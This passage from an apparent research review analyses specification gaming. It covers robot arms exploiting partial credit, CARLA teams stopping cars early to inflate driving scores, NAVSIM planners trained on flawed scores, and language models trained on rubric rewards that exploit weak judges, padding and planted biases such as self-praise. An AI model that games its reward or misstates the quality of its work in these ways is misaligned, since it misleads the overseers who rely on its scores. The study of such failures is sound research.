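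They also present a rule for stopping training early that provably avoids the drop. Any such guarantee has to assume something about how far the proxy is from the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues make their assumption explicit. Let $r$ be the correlation between the two rewards under the base policy, and let $D$ measure how far the new policy's visits to states and actions depart from the base policy's (the $\chi^2$ divergence). If we measure both gains over the base policy in standard deviations,

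$$\text{true gain} \ \ge\ \frac{1}{r}\left(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,D}\right).$$

With a correlation of 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and a departure of 1, the true gain is at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5. If the same proxy gain takes a departure of 4, the bound is −0.25, which doesn't guarantee any improvement. The bound holds only if the new policy never does anything the base policy never does. In the traffic simulation, penalizing departure from the base policy raised the true reward to about −1,150, twice as good as the base policy. But that penalty strength was the best of several, judged by the true reward, which a designer normally can't measure.

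More capable systems make this premise more plausible. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of language models before and after reinforcement learning trained them to reason step by step. The rate of gaming rose by 32% to 170%. Part of the increase reflects ability, since some of the earlier models could not get far enough in the harder tasks to game them. Evidence specifically on graded rules comes from driving benchmarks and from language models trained on rubrics.

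### Hard cases

Suppose a truck drifts into a car's lane, and the car can escape only by driving at 60 km/h in a 45 km/h zone for three seconds. The car breaks the speed limit, but it isn't gaming the score, because the designer wouldn't prefer any of the alternatives. If the score covers only speed, a car that stays at 45 km/h and lets the truck hit it gets a perfect score. If training produced that behavior because of the score, the car is gaming the score even though it obeys the limit. Speeding could also be gaming if the score waives the penalty whenever a collision is close, because a car could learn to follow others so closely that the waiver always applies.

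An allowance for violations is harder to judge. Suppose a designer permits 60 seconds above the speed limit on each trip. The car that made up a lost kilometre with a 34-second burst at 150 km/h stays within that allowance. If the designer meant the time to be used for any purpose, the burst is foolish but not gaming. If the allowance was for overtaking slow vehicles, it is gaming. The car drives the same way in both cases, so its log can't show whether it gamed the rule. The designer has to write down the purpose of the allowance before training. A score can also create an allowance by accident, as in the Chinese driving contest, where an eleventh violation in a scenario added no penalty.

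A policy that failed to learn isn't gaming. *Specification gaming examples in AI*, an early collection of cases, limits the term to behaviors that are "clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions". For example, the two-legged robot that Berducci and colleagues trained on robustness stayed safe but never reached the end of its course. It wasn't gaming its score, because reaching the end was what the designers wanted and would also have raised the score. Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, read literally, could count such a policy as hacking if it did worse than the base policy, so the definition also needs to require that the proxy score went up.

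One way to tell a faulty score from failed training is to score a known good run with the same formula. If the good run scores higher than the learned policy, the usual explanation is that training failed. The boat, however, outscored human players, so the score was at fault and more training would not have helped.

The flipped brick is an exception. Krakovna and colleagues describe its reward as a reward for height, but it was a pass-or-fail test inside a graded reward. In the original experiment, *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (Popov, Heess and colleagues, 2017), the robot arm learned nothing from a reward for stacking alone. The researchers therefore added 0.25 points for lifting the brick at least 3 centimetres above the table, "which is only possible if the arm is holding the brick". But in one version they measured the height from the wrong point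 on the brick, and the arm could earn the points by turning the brick over.

A completed stack earned 1 point, four times as much as a flipped brick, so the highest-scoring policy did what the designers wanted. Flipping was still gaming, because it outscored other behavior that the arm could have learned during training and that the designers would have preferred. An arm that flips the brick every time earns 0.25 points per step, while an arm that lifts it properly in half of its attempts earns about 0.125, even though lifting is a step towards stacking. Skalse and colleagues likewise note that some known examples of hacking do not earn the highest possible proxy score.

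Another of Popov and colleagues' arms grasped the brick but did not stack it, because it would have stopped earning the grasping reward before it earned the stacking reward. If a failed attempt earns nothing, stacking has a higher expected reward than holding only when it succeeds more than a quarter of the time. An arm that is still learning succeeds less often than that, so holding the brick without stacking it is also gaming, even though the grasp was real.

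Popov and colleagues also trained the arm without partial credit. They started each practice run at a random point along a successful attempt, so the arm often began close to finishing. Rewarded only for stacking, every arm they trained this way learned the task. The method needs a controller or a person who can already do the task, which many designers of graded rules don't have.

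## Driving benchmarks whose rule scores were gamed

CARLA is an open-source driving simulator with a public leaderboard that ranks self-driving software by a graded rule score. In version 2.0 of the leaderboard, a car drives along routes several kilometres long through simulated traffic. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* defines the driving score for a route as

$$R\prod_j p_j^{\,n_j},$$

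where $R$ is the percentage of the route that the car completes and $n_j$ is the number of infractions of type $j$. The factor $p_j$ is 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for hitting another vehicle, 0.70 for running a red light and 0.80 for running a stop sign.

Suppose a car runs one red light in every tenth of the route. If it finishes, it scores 100 × 0.7¹⁰ = 2.8. If it stops for good after three tenths, it scores 30 × 0.7³ = 10.3. Driving a fourth tenth would increase $R$ by a third but cut the penalty factor by 30%, lowering the score to 9.6. Each further tenth would lower it more.

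*Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues, 2024) reports that each of the leaderboard's published routes contains around 100 scenarios, such as a blocked lane or a pedestrian stepping out. A car can handle 90 of them correctly and still collect ten infractions.

A car that stops incurs no other penalty. If the car takes no action for 180 seconds, the leaderboard ends the route and moves on to the next one. The leaderboard penalizes cars that drive much more slowly than nearby traffic, but only each time they complete a quarter of the route, so a car that stops before the first quarter never incurs that penalty.

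### Stopping on purpose

Zimmerlin and colleagues calculated the best place to stop. Their system, TransFuser++, had learned to drive by imitating a rule-based planner. Suppose its infractions multiply the score by $I$ for every kilometre it drives. If it completes a fraction $x$ of a route that is $L$ kilometres long, its expected score is about

$$S(x) = 100\,x\,I^{Lx}.$$

Setting the derivative of $\ln S$ to zero gives $1/x + L\ln I = 0$, so the best distance to drive is

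$$Lx = \frac{1}{-\ln I}.$$

The best distance to drive does not depend on the length of the route. If the car runs one red light per kilometre, the best distance is 2.8 km, and with the team's estimate of $I = 0.43$ it is 1.18 km. Finishing a route of 10.3 km gives the highest score only if $I$ is above 0.907, which corresponds to running roughly one red light every 3.7 km. Because their numbers were estimates, Zimmerlin and colleagues set the car's target speed to zero after 1.5 km. They also ran the same software without this stop on the leaderboard's validation routes.

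| | Share of route completed | Penalty factor | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives on | 68.5% | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| Stops early | 11.5% | 0.43 | 5.10 |

Stopping raised the score more than fivefold, although the car covered only a sixth of the distance.

This mattered in the leaderboard's 2024 competition. In the track without detailed maps, the winning team scored 6.9 out of 100, 23% ahead of its nearest competitor, as MattRoweEAIF (2024) reported in *CARLA CVPR Autonomous Grand Challenge winners announced!* Zimmerlin's team came second with 5.6. The winner completed only 18.1% of the route distance on average. Zimmerlin and colleagues infer from such low figures that every good entry stopped early, "either explicitly or implicitly". Low completion alone doesn't show intent, because a car that gets stuck also completes little of its route. But the CARLA organizers confirmed that participants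 had learned to look for the best moment to stop, and said that such strategies "go against the spirit of the leaderboard".

Here the designers, not the driving policy, gamed the score. They worked out that stopping would raise it, added the stop by hand, disclosed it and proposed a better formula. TransFuser++ itself learned by imitating a planner that completes 92% of the validation routes, and its training didn't use the driving score. A policy trained on that score with reinforcement learning might well learn to stop by itself, since stopping raises the score.

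### Two repairs

Version 2.1 of the leaderboard, which CARLA introduced in March 2025, replaces the product of penalties with a fraction. In CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, the driving score is

$$\frac{R}{1+\sum_j c_j n_j},$$

where $c_j$ is 1.0 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.70 for hitting a vehicle, 0.40 for a red light and 0.25 for a stop sign. The first offence costs almost the same as before. One red light multiplies the score by 0.71 instead of 0.70, and one collision with a pedestrian halves it in both versions. The difference is in how offences accumulate, since ten red lights now multiply the score by 0.20 instead of 0.028.

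Zimmerlin and colleagues proposed a normalized driving score, which uses the number of infractions per kilometre instead of the total. If $d$ is the distance driven in kilometres, the score is

$$R\prod_j p_j^{\,n_j/d}.$$

In their own tests they also multiplied every $p_j$ by 0.2, to keep the results in the same range as the old scores.

The table compares the formulas on a 10 km route. In the first two columns of scores, the car runs one red light every kilometre. In the last two, it drives nine kilometres without a fault and would run one red light in the tenth.

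| Score | Ten red lights, finishes | Stops after 3 km | One late red light, finishes | Stops after 9 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 2.0 | 2.8 | 10.3 | 70 | 90 |
| Version 2.1 | 20 | 13.6 | 71.4 | 90 |
| Normalized | 70 | 21 | 96.5 | 90 |
| Normalized, factors × 0.2 | 14 | 4.2 | 82.2 | 90 |

Both repairs reward finishing when infractions are evenly spread. But version 2.1 still favors stopping before a predictable mistake. If a car's offences so far add up to $s = \sum_j c_j n_j$, driving another $\Delta R$ at the cost of an offence $c$ raises the score only if

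$$\frac{\Delta R}{R} > \frac{c}{1+s}.$$

A team therefore has the strongest reason to stop its car when the car has a clean record. The team would have to predict where the car will fail to exploit this, which is harder than choosing a distance. That may be possible, though, because Zimmerlin and colleagues list the scenarios that TransFuser++ often gets wrong, such as turning left across oncoming traffic.

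The normalized score avoids the problem in this example but is lenient. A collision with a pedestrian on a 10 km route lowers the score by only about 7 points out of 100. Multiplying the factors by 0.2 makes the score stricter but also changes the offences' relative penalties. Originally, hitting a pedestrian lowered the score about as much as running two red lights (0.5 versus 0.7² = 0.49). With factors of 0.10 and 0.14, it lowers the score only slightly more than running one red light.

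Shorter routes also weaken the incentive to stop. Bench2Drive, another CARLA benchmark, uses 220 routes of about 150 metres with one difficult scenario each. A car that hits another vehicle but finishes such a route still scores 60, so stopping before the collision raises the score only if the scenario comes late in the route. But such short routes don't test long-term planning, as Koran, Sinodinos and colleagues (2026) point out in *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets*.

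Researchers have since replaced the flawed formula in different ways. Koran and colleagues use the 2.1 formula without early stopping, and warn that earlier published results for two leading systems relied on the flawed one. In their tests, TransFuser++ scored 4.4 and completed 39% of the validation routes. *PlanT 2.0* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025) uses the normalized score for the same routes, so its results aren't comparable with those of Koran and colleagues.

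### Rewards that preferred a crash

Researchers used the CARLA score only to compare finished systems. When they also use a flawed formula to train a system, the flaw can affect how the car drives at every moment. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) looked for such flaws in 19 papers that used reinforcement learning to train simulated cars.

In 13 of the papers, the reward included points for behavior that usually goes with good driving, such as staying near the centre of the lane, overtaking or not changing lanes. But a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Knox and colleagues consider reward shaping of this kind unsafe unless the designer has a guarantee that it won't harm learning, such as the proof that potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged.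 They studied eight of the 13 papers in detail, and none of those eight discussed such a guarantee.

They then compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. Of the nine reward functions for which they could calculate both totals, seven gave the crash the higher score.

To test the other two, Knox and colleagues asked how often a car could crash before it would score higher by staying parked. Suppose a reward gives 10 points per kilometre and subtracts 100 for a crash, and every trip is 10 km long. A successful trip scores 100, a crash halfway scores 50 − 100 = −50, and a parked car scores 0. If one trip in three succeeds, the car crashes once every 10 km on average, and its average score is also 0. Driving therefore scores higher than parking as long as crashes are rarer than that. Raising the threshold to one crash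 every 100,000 km would require a penalty of a million points.

Even the strictest of the nine published rewards would have allowed a car to crash 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues roughly estimate a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 does. One of the nine was designed for a racing game, so real-world safety standards don't apply to it.

These are faults in formulas, and there is much less evidence that trained cars exploited them. Knox and colleagues found no "blatantly catastrophic loopholes" in the policies. Their one example of a learned loophole is a racing car that stayed in the centre of the track instead of taking the best line, because its reward function favoured the centre. They suspect that designers had already removed anything worse. All eight teams that described their design process had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. This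 shows only that the reward worked with one algorithm and one length of training. Designers probably train the final system for longer than the test versions, which gives it more opportunity to exploit any remaining flaws.

### Omission in NAVSIM

Developers now also train planners directly on benchmark scores. One such benchmark, NAVSIM, uses recordings of real traffic. The planner sees a recorded moment and proposes a plan for the next four seconds. A simulated controller then steers the car along the plan while all other road users repeat their recorded movements. Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Score Becomes the Target*, give the score as

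$$\text{PDMS} = \text{NC} \times \text{DAC} \times \frac{5\,\text{EP} + 5\,\text{TTC} + 2\,\text{C}}{12}.$$

NC is 0 if the car causes a collision, 0.5 if it only hits a static object and 1 otherwise. DAC is 1 if the car stays on the drivable area and 0 if it doesn't. The other terms, which also lie between 0 and 1, measure progress along the route (EP), time to collision (TTC) and comfort (C).

NAVSIM also checks whether the car drives in the right direction, but gives this term a weight of zero. The older benchmark nuPlan, whose score has a similar structure, does count direction. According to *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024), nuPlan multiplies the whole score by 0, 0.5 or 1 depending on direction. Its weighted average also includes the speed limit, with a weight of 4 out of 16.

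Zhu and colleagues built pairs of plans to measure the effect of this omission. One plan in each pair followed the centre of the route, and the other had the same speeds but ran 1.75 or 3.5 metres to one side, in a lane for oncoming traffic. They kept 42 pairs in which both plans avoided collisions, stayed on the road, made nearly equal progress and had identical scores for time to collision and comfort. The wrong-way plans covered an average of 8.80 metres in the wrong direction, yet the average difference in score was only 0.00002. If the score had been multiplied by a term for driving direction, as in nuPlan, the wrong-way plans would have lost 0.80 on average.

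The researchers wrote those plans themselves, so the pairs show only that a planner could drive the wrong way without losing points. To see the effect of optimization, Zhu and colleagues compared released planners that had learned by imitation with the same planners after reinforcement learning. The table also shows the score from NAVSIM's second version, EPDMS, which includes direction and lane keeping. Heading jitter measures how much a plan wobbles from side to side, in radians, and lower is better.

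| Planner | PDMS | EPDMS | Direction | Lane keeping | Heading jitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | 0.863 → 0.905 | 0.834 → 0.854 | 0.980 → 0.967 | 0.860 → 0.802 | 0.50 → 1.69 |
| ReCogDrive-8B | 0.869 → 0.903 | 0.842 → 0.859 | 0.980 → 0.974 | 0.857 → 0.832 | 0.64 → 1.56 |
| DiffusionDrive | 0.881 → 0.909 | 0.852 → 0.855 | 0.981 → 0.968 | 0.860 → 0.840 | 0.62 → 1.99 |
| NoRD | 0.738 → 0.846 | 0.715 → 0.812 | 0.946 → 0.963 | 0.813 → 0.827 | 0.99 → 0.78 |

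Both versions of ReCogDrive were trained with the PDMS itself as the reward. They improved on that score, but their direction compliance and lane keeping got worse. They also improved on the broader score, by about half as much. A designer who weighs the rules as the broader score does would still choose the trained planner over the original, but would prefer one that made the same progress without drifting out of its lane. DiffusionDrive's gain almost disappears on the broader score, and the remaining difference could be due to chance.

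NoRD, which also trained on the PDMS, improved on every measure in the table. It started from a much lower score, so it could gain a lot just by avoiding collisions and staying on the road. Its average progress score rose by 0.09 even though its plans became slower and shorter, because a plan that fails either check gets zero for progress, and the share of plans that passed both rose from 82% to 92%. NoRD also chooses its plans from a fixed set derived from human driving, which may have ruled out the odd trajectories that other planners learned. Zhu and colleagues mention both facts but have not tested whether the fixed set made the difference.

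Searching for a high score can have a similar effect without any training. A method called TOAD generates many candidate plans, predicts their scores and generates new candidates similar to the best ones. In a set of difficult scenes, one round of this search raised the PDMS of the top candidate by 0.008 but lowered direction compliance from 0.94 to 0.91. When TOAD chooses a plan, it also penalizes discomfort and departures from the original proposals, so its choice can differ from the top candidate. After ten rounds, the plans it chose had a direction compliance of 0.931, compared with 0.906 for the top candidates. In a version of TOAD whose target included direction, search raised compliance slightly.

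### Thresholds that hide changes

NAVSIM's comfort term has almost no influence on the score. It compares six quantities, such as acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes), with fixed limits, and is 1 if the car stays within all of them and 0 otherwise. Across all the planners and scenes that Zhu and colleagues evaluated on the main test set, comfort failed in 410 of 291,504 cases, or 0.14%. One of the six checks could never fail, because the simulation always sets sideways acceleration to zero. Almost every plan gets the full 2 points out of 12 for comfort, so the term does very little to reward smoother driving.

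As a result, many plans tie for the top score. One planner produced 800 candidates for each of 450 scenes, and in 274 scenes candidates with different amounts of jitter shared the highest score. The average tie included about 147 candidates.

The same happens in nuPlan, which tests planners over 15 seconds of driving. When the surrounding traffic replayed its recorded movements, the score of a planner called Plan-R1 rose from 0.855 to 0.889 after reinforcement learning. The planner left the road less often and kept to the speed limit more. Its average peak jerk along the direction of travel rose by 18%, but the comfort term hardly changed (from 0.999 to 0.997) because the jerk stayed within the comfort limit. The extra jerk is a loss only if the designers wanted a smoother ride than that limit requires.

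Adding a rule that a benchmark had left out can introduce a new threshold. The direction term in NAVSIM's second version gives a full score to a car that travels less than 2 metres against oncoming traffic within about a second, so a car can drive in the wrong lane at walking pace without losing points.

### From the plan to the executed motion

NAVSIM and nuPlan score the motion of the simulated car, which can differ from the plan. Karnchanachari and colleagues explain that nuPlan requires a controller partly to "prevent users from cheating", since a planner could otherwise propose movements that no car can make. But a controller also smooths a rough plan before scoring.

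After reinforcement learning, the average peak acceleration in ReCogDrive-2B's plans rose from 1.14 to 2.84 metres per second squared, while the simulated car's peak rose only from 0.88 to 1.20. To test how much this roughness affects the score, Zhu and colleagues edited finished plans. Smoothing the positions in DiffusionDrive's plans removed at least 70% of the jitter and changed the average score by less than 0.01. For another planner, Qwen-Drive, they nearly halved the sharpest changes of speed, and the score changed by 0.0002.

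Grading comfort more finely wouldn't solve this. When the researchers replaced the pass-or-fail comfort term with each of three graded versions, the newer DiffusionDrive kept its lead over the older model. The graded terms still measured the car's motion after the controller had smoothed it.

Scoring the executed motion is reasonable because passengers feel the car's motion, not its plan. But a rough plan becomes a problem if the car later runs with a different controller, or if the planner's next decision depends on how the car carried out the last one.

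### Gains that reverse

Across different systems, the NAVSIM score predicts fairly well how a car drives, even though it tests a single plan and a real car replans continuously. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared eight planners' NAVSIM scores with their driving scores on Bench2Drive, where each car replans and traffic reacts to it. The rank correlation was 0.90, with 1 meaning identical rankings.

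The clearest exception was SafeDrive, which had the best safety scores of the eight planners but ranked third on NAVSIM and fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute this to penalties for driving too slowly. That explanation is doubtful, because the version of the Bench2Drive score they used leaves those penalties out, and two planners with lower progress scores than SafeDrive beat it.

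Zhu and colleagues tested whether optimizing one system for the score improves its driving, which a correlation across eight systems doesn't show. Their simulator produces new camera images from the car's current position and lets the planner replan every half second. They used 288 four-second scenes, chosen because another planner had failed in them. In half of the tests a controller steered the car, as in NAVSIM, and in the other half, which they call playback, the car followed each plan exactly. The table gives the average PDMS before and after optimization, which was reinforcement learning for the first four planners and search for TOAD.

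| Planner | With a controller | With playback |
|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | 0.580 → 0.798 | 0.688 → 0.452 |
| ReCogDrive-8B | 0.628 → 0.786 | 0.690 → 0.490 |
| Qwen-Drive | 0.697 → 0.834 | 0.787 → 0.398 |
| NoRD | 0.462 → 0.648 | 0.516 → 0.672 |
| TOAD | 0.843 → 0.916 | 0.761 → 0.854 |

All five planners improved with a controller, but three of them got much worse with playback. Qwen-Drive left the road in 111 scenes after reinforcement learning, compared with 26 before.

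The problem developed as the planner replanned, not simply because playback exposed a bad first plan. When the researchers fixed Qwen-Drive's first plan and changed only how the car carried it out, the score changed by 0.005. In an earlier set of 287 playback tests, 83% of the trained planner's plans had the car slow down between half a second and one second ahead, but the planner replaced each plan after half a second, before the slowdown began. On average, the new plan's speed was 2.2 metres per second higher than the old plan's for the same moment. In 196 scenes, all seven revisions raised the planned speed, compared with one scene before reinforcement learning. In one case the car accelerated from 18 to 62 km/h in four seconds and left the road. A test of a single plan includes the planned slowdown, which a car that keeps replanning may never carry out.

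The reversal shows that these planners' gains depended on the controller, and real cars have different controllers. But playback is less realistic than a controller, because no real car follows a plan exactly, so the reversal doesn't show that the planners would drive worse on a real road. The tests also covered only short, difficult scenes in which other traffic didn't react.

Unlike the CARLA teams, the developers of ReCogDrive and Qwen-Drive did not program the behavior that failed under playback. Training may have favored this behavior because the controller concealed it, but that isn't certain. Zhu and colleagues point out that Qwen-Drive's plans became easier for the controller to follow after reinforcement learning, which doesn't fit the idea that the planner simply learned to rely on the controller's corrections. Training the same planner once with the controller and once with playback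 would help settle the question.

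## Language models trained on rubric scores

Driving benchmarks score quantities that a simulator can measure, such as speed and distance. Tasks like giving medical advice have no comparable quantities, so developers who train language models on them often write a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria. Another language model, the judge, checks whether an answer meets each criterion, and the weighted total becomes the reward.

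### From written criteria to a reward

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the reward for an answer as

$$R = \frac{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k\,g_k + \sum_{k:\,w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|},$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the judge decides that the criterion is true of the answer and 0 otherwise. Criteria with positive weights describe things the answer should do. Criteria with negative weights describe faults, and an answer earns their points by avoiding them.

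Suppose a parent asks how much paracetamol to give a feverish toddler. Answer A is long and friendly but recommends a dangerous dose. Answer B gives the correct dose in one plain sentence.

| Criterion | Weight | Points for A | Points for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests ways to keep the child comfortable | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Explains when to call a doctor | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Uses plain language | 2 | 2 | 2 |
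| Recommends more than the safe dose | −4 | 0 | 4 |
| Reward | | 8/12 = 0.67 | 6/12 = 0.50 |

Answer A scores higher because it gains more points for its tips on comfort and doctors than it loses for the dangerous dose. To ensure that no answer with a dangerous dose beats one with a safe dose, the designer would have to give that fault a weight above 8, more than all the other criteria combined. Each easy criterion added to the rubric raises this threshold and dilutes the fault, much as harmless moments dilute a violation in an average.

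*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) uses a slightly different formula, which subtracts points for faults, divides by the positive weights alone and raises negative results to zero. Answer A then scores 0.50 and answer B 0.25, so the ranking is the same. But once an answer's total reaches zero, further faults don't lower the score, as with the eleventh violation in the Chinese driving contest.

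Some judges give each criterion a fractional score instead of a yes or no. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) shows that criteria with equal weights can then contribute unequal rewards. For example, if meeting one criterion raises its score from 0.1 to 0.9, and meeting another raises its score only from 0.4 to 0.6, meeting the first adds four times as much reward.

Most of the experiments below use a training method called GRPO (group relative policy optimization). The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely.

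### When the judge is wrong

An answer can earn undeserved reward because the judge misapplies the rubric or because the rubric leaves something out. Mahmoud and colleagues tested for these problems separately.

To measure judge error, the researchers kept the prompts, answers and rubrics the same and changed only the judge. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on medical and science questions, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) regraded the answers but did not affect training. On the original model's answers, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong judge agreed on 92% in both fields.

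Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly credited. The exploitation rate is the share of these criteria, by weight, that all three panel members rejected.

| | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Two larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed a similar rise in medicine under the weak judge.

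The exploitation rate can rise without answers getting worse, because once a model has made most of the genuine improvements it can, mistaken credits form a larger share of the new ones. But under the weak judge, the model's score also fell on HealthBench, a separate benchmark of medical conversations with criteria written by doctors. The score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then slipped to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of the gain. Under the strong judge, it reached 0.319 and stayed close to that.

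Some of the remaining 15–28% under the strong judge may be ordinary disagreement. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the models' verdicts with those of human experts, and the strong judge matched the experts about as well as the panel members did.

They also used language models to sort 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by the type of mistake:

- **Partial credit (36%).** The answer met only part of the criterion. For example, a judge might pass a criterion about a drug's risks to the liver and the kidneys when the answer mentions only the liver.
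- **Implied content (35%).** The judge credited something that the answer never stated, such as the reason for a recommendation.
- **Loose matching (29%).** The judge accepted a related concept, or any answer on the right topic, in place of the specific claim.

The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions.

A model can also learn to earn credit by asserting that its answer is correct. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), 4,096 answers from a model trained on rubric rewards scored 0.83 on average. The average fell to 0.42 after a judge that had to quote supporting text regraded the suspicious ones. For 41% of prompts, all eight of the model's answers had originally received full marks, so the rubric score gave GRPO no signal for favoring one over another.

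### When the rubric is incomplete

To look for gaps in the rubrics, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original model's answers to 500 prompts with those of the medical model trained with the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it didn't. The table shows the panel's average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

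| | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubric itself ranks answers differently from a reader who cares about accuracy and brevity, so a model can game it even with a better judge. About 90% of the weight in these rubrics was on criteria that an answer meets by including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Less than 9% was on avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The answers nearly tripled in length.

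However, the judges without the rubric weren't neutral, because they were told to rate conciseness and to score a long answer with several errors below a short, fully accurate one. The longer answers contained more false claims mainly because they contained more claims. When the model met more inclusion criteria, its number of errors tended to rise, but the proportion of its claims that were wrong did not.

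*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports a similar reversal. After rubric training, Qwen3-4B's score on HealthBench's detailed rubrics rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on a separate set of doctors' criteria, which include whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The paper attributes the drop to the weighted sum. In a test on the original model's answers, naming an extra medical item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9.

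The paper's remedy is to group related criteria. An answer earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group and avoids a stated failure, such as delaying urgent care. This raised the score on the doctors' criteria from 26.0 to 36.8, still far below the original model's 54.1. Points continue to add up across groups, which may explain some of the remaining gap.

The harm from rubric training varies by subject, and judges can disagree sharply about it. Two judges working without a rubric preferred the original model in 66% and 94% of medical comparisons, but both almost always preferred the trained model for creative writing. In science, one preferred the original model in 1% of comparisons and the other in 90%, so a single judge without a rubric is a weak standard of quality.

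### Planting a bias in the judge

In ordinary training, it is hard to tell which of a judge's preferences a model has learned to exploit. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore planted known preferences. Their test environment, CHERRL, uses the reward

$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{clean}} + \alpha\, b,$$

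where $J_{\text{clean}}$ is an ordinary rubric score between 0 and 1, and $b$ is 1 if the answer shows a chosen habit and 0 otherwise. The bonus $\alpha$ was 0.5 in the main experiments. Because CHERRL records the two parts separately, the researchers can see when the reward rises without any improvement in the clean score.

They trained Qwen3-4B with each of four habits on two datasets, HealthBench and VerInstruct, which tests instruction following. They counted gaming as starting at the step when the bonus made up a noticeable part of the average reward and the habit had become common among top-scoring answers. Gaming occurred in six of the eight combinations of habit and dataset.

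| Rewarded habit | Dataset | Gaming began at step | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm closing phrases | HealthBench | 68 | 1.02 |
| Particular words | HealthBench | 91 | 0.91 |
| Particular words | VerInstruct | 116 | 1.09 |
| Fixed layout | VerInstruct | 301 | 0.86 |
| Self-praise | HealthBench | 460 | 0.57 |
| Self-praise | VerInstruct | 478 | 0.53 |
| Warm closing phrases | VerInstruct | Not observed | |
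| Fixed layout | HealthBench | Not observed | |

The odds ratio compares how often the habit appeared in good and poor answers during the first 60 steps. A value of 1 means no connection, and a value below 1 means the habit was less common in good answers. Within each dataset, gaming began later when the ratio was lower. Wang and colleagues suggest that training for quality also reinforces habits that accompany good answers, so the model encounters the bonus sooner. They suspect that the habits in the two settings without gaming were too rare for the model to encounter in time.

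The evidence for the odds-ratio explanation is thin, with only three habits per dataset. Wang and colleagues also varied the bonus in two settings and state that the pattern held at every size. But with bonuses of 0.3 and 1, gaming began much later for the fixed layout on VerInstruct (steps 316 and 262) than for the particular words on HealthBench (steps 133 and 70), even though the layout had the higher odds ratio. A larger bonus made gaming start earlier in both settings.

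Once the model had discovered a habit, the habit seems to have spread faster if the model could produce it easily. When the researchers asked for each habit directly, the model produced the fixed layout in 66% of attempts and the other habits in at least 95%. The layout took about 140 steps to spread from 20% to 30% of top-scoring answers, whatever the bonus. On HealthBench, the particular words spread from 20% to 60% within 30 steps.

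Gaming also reduced the benefits of training. The original model scored 42.8 on HealthBench. It scored 47.4 after training without a planted bias, but 36.1 after training with a bonus for self-praise. However, the bonus in the main experiments was half the full range of the rubric score, which is probably much larger than most real judges' biases.

### Dropping criteria at random

A fixed rubric can reward the same shortcut at every training step. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, try to prevent this by removing a new random part of each rubric at each step, usually 30% or 50% of the criteria. Within each step, all answers to the same prompt are still scored on the same criteria, so their scores remain comparable.

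They trained three sizes of Qwen3 with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, then had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade the trained models' answers on separate benchmarks. The table shows the average scores Sonnet gave to answers from late in training, between steps 400 and 600.

| Model size and subject | Full rubric | 30% dropped | 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
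| 4 billion, medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 1.7 billion, medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 8 billion, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In science, the largest model's score fell 21.5 points from its peak with the full rubric and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. In medicine, dropping 60% of the criteria gave slightly worse results than dropping none, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered enough of what makes an answer good.

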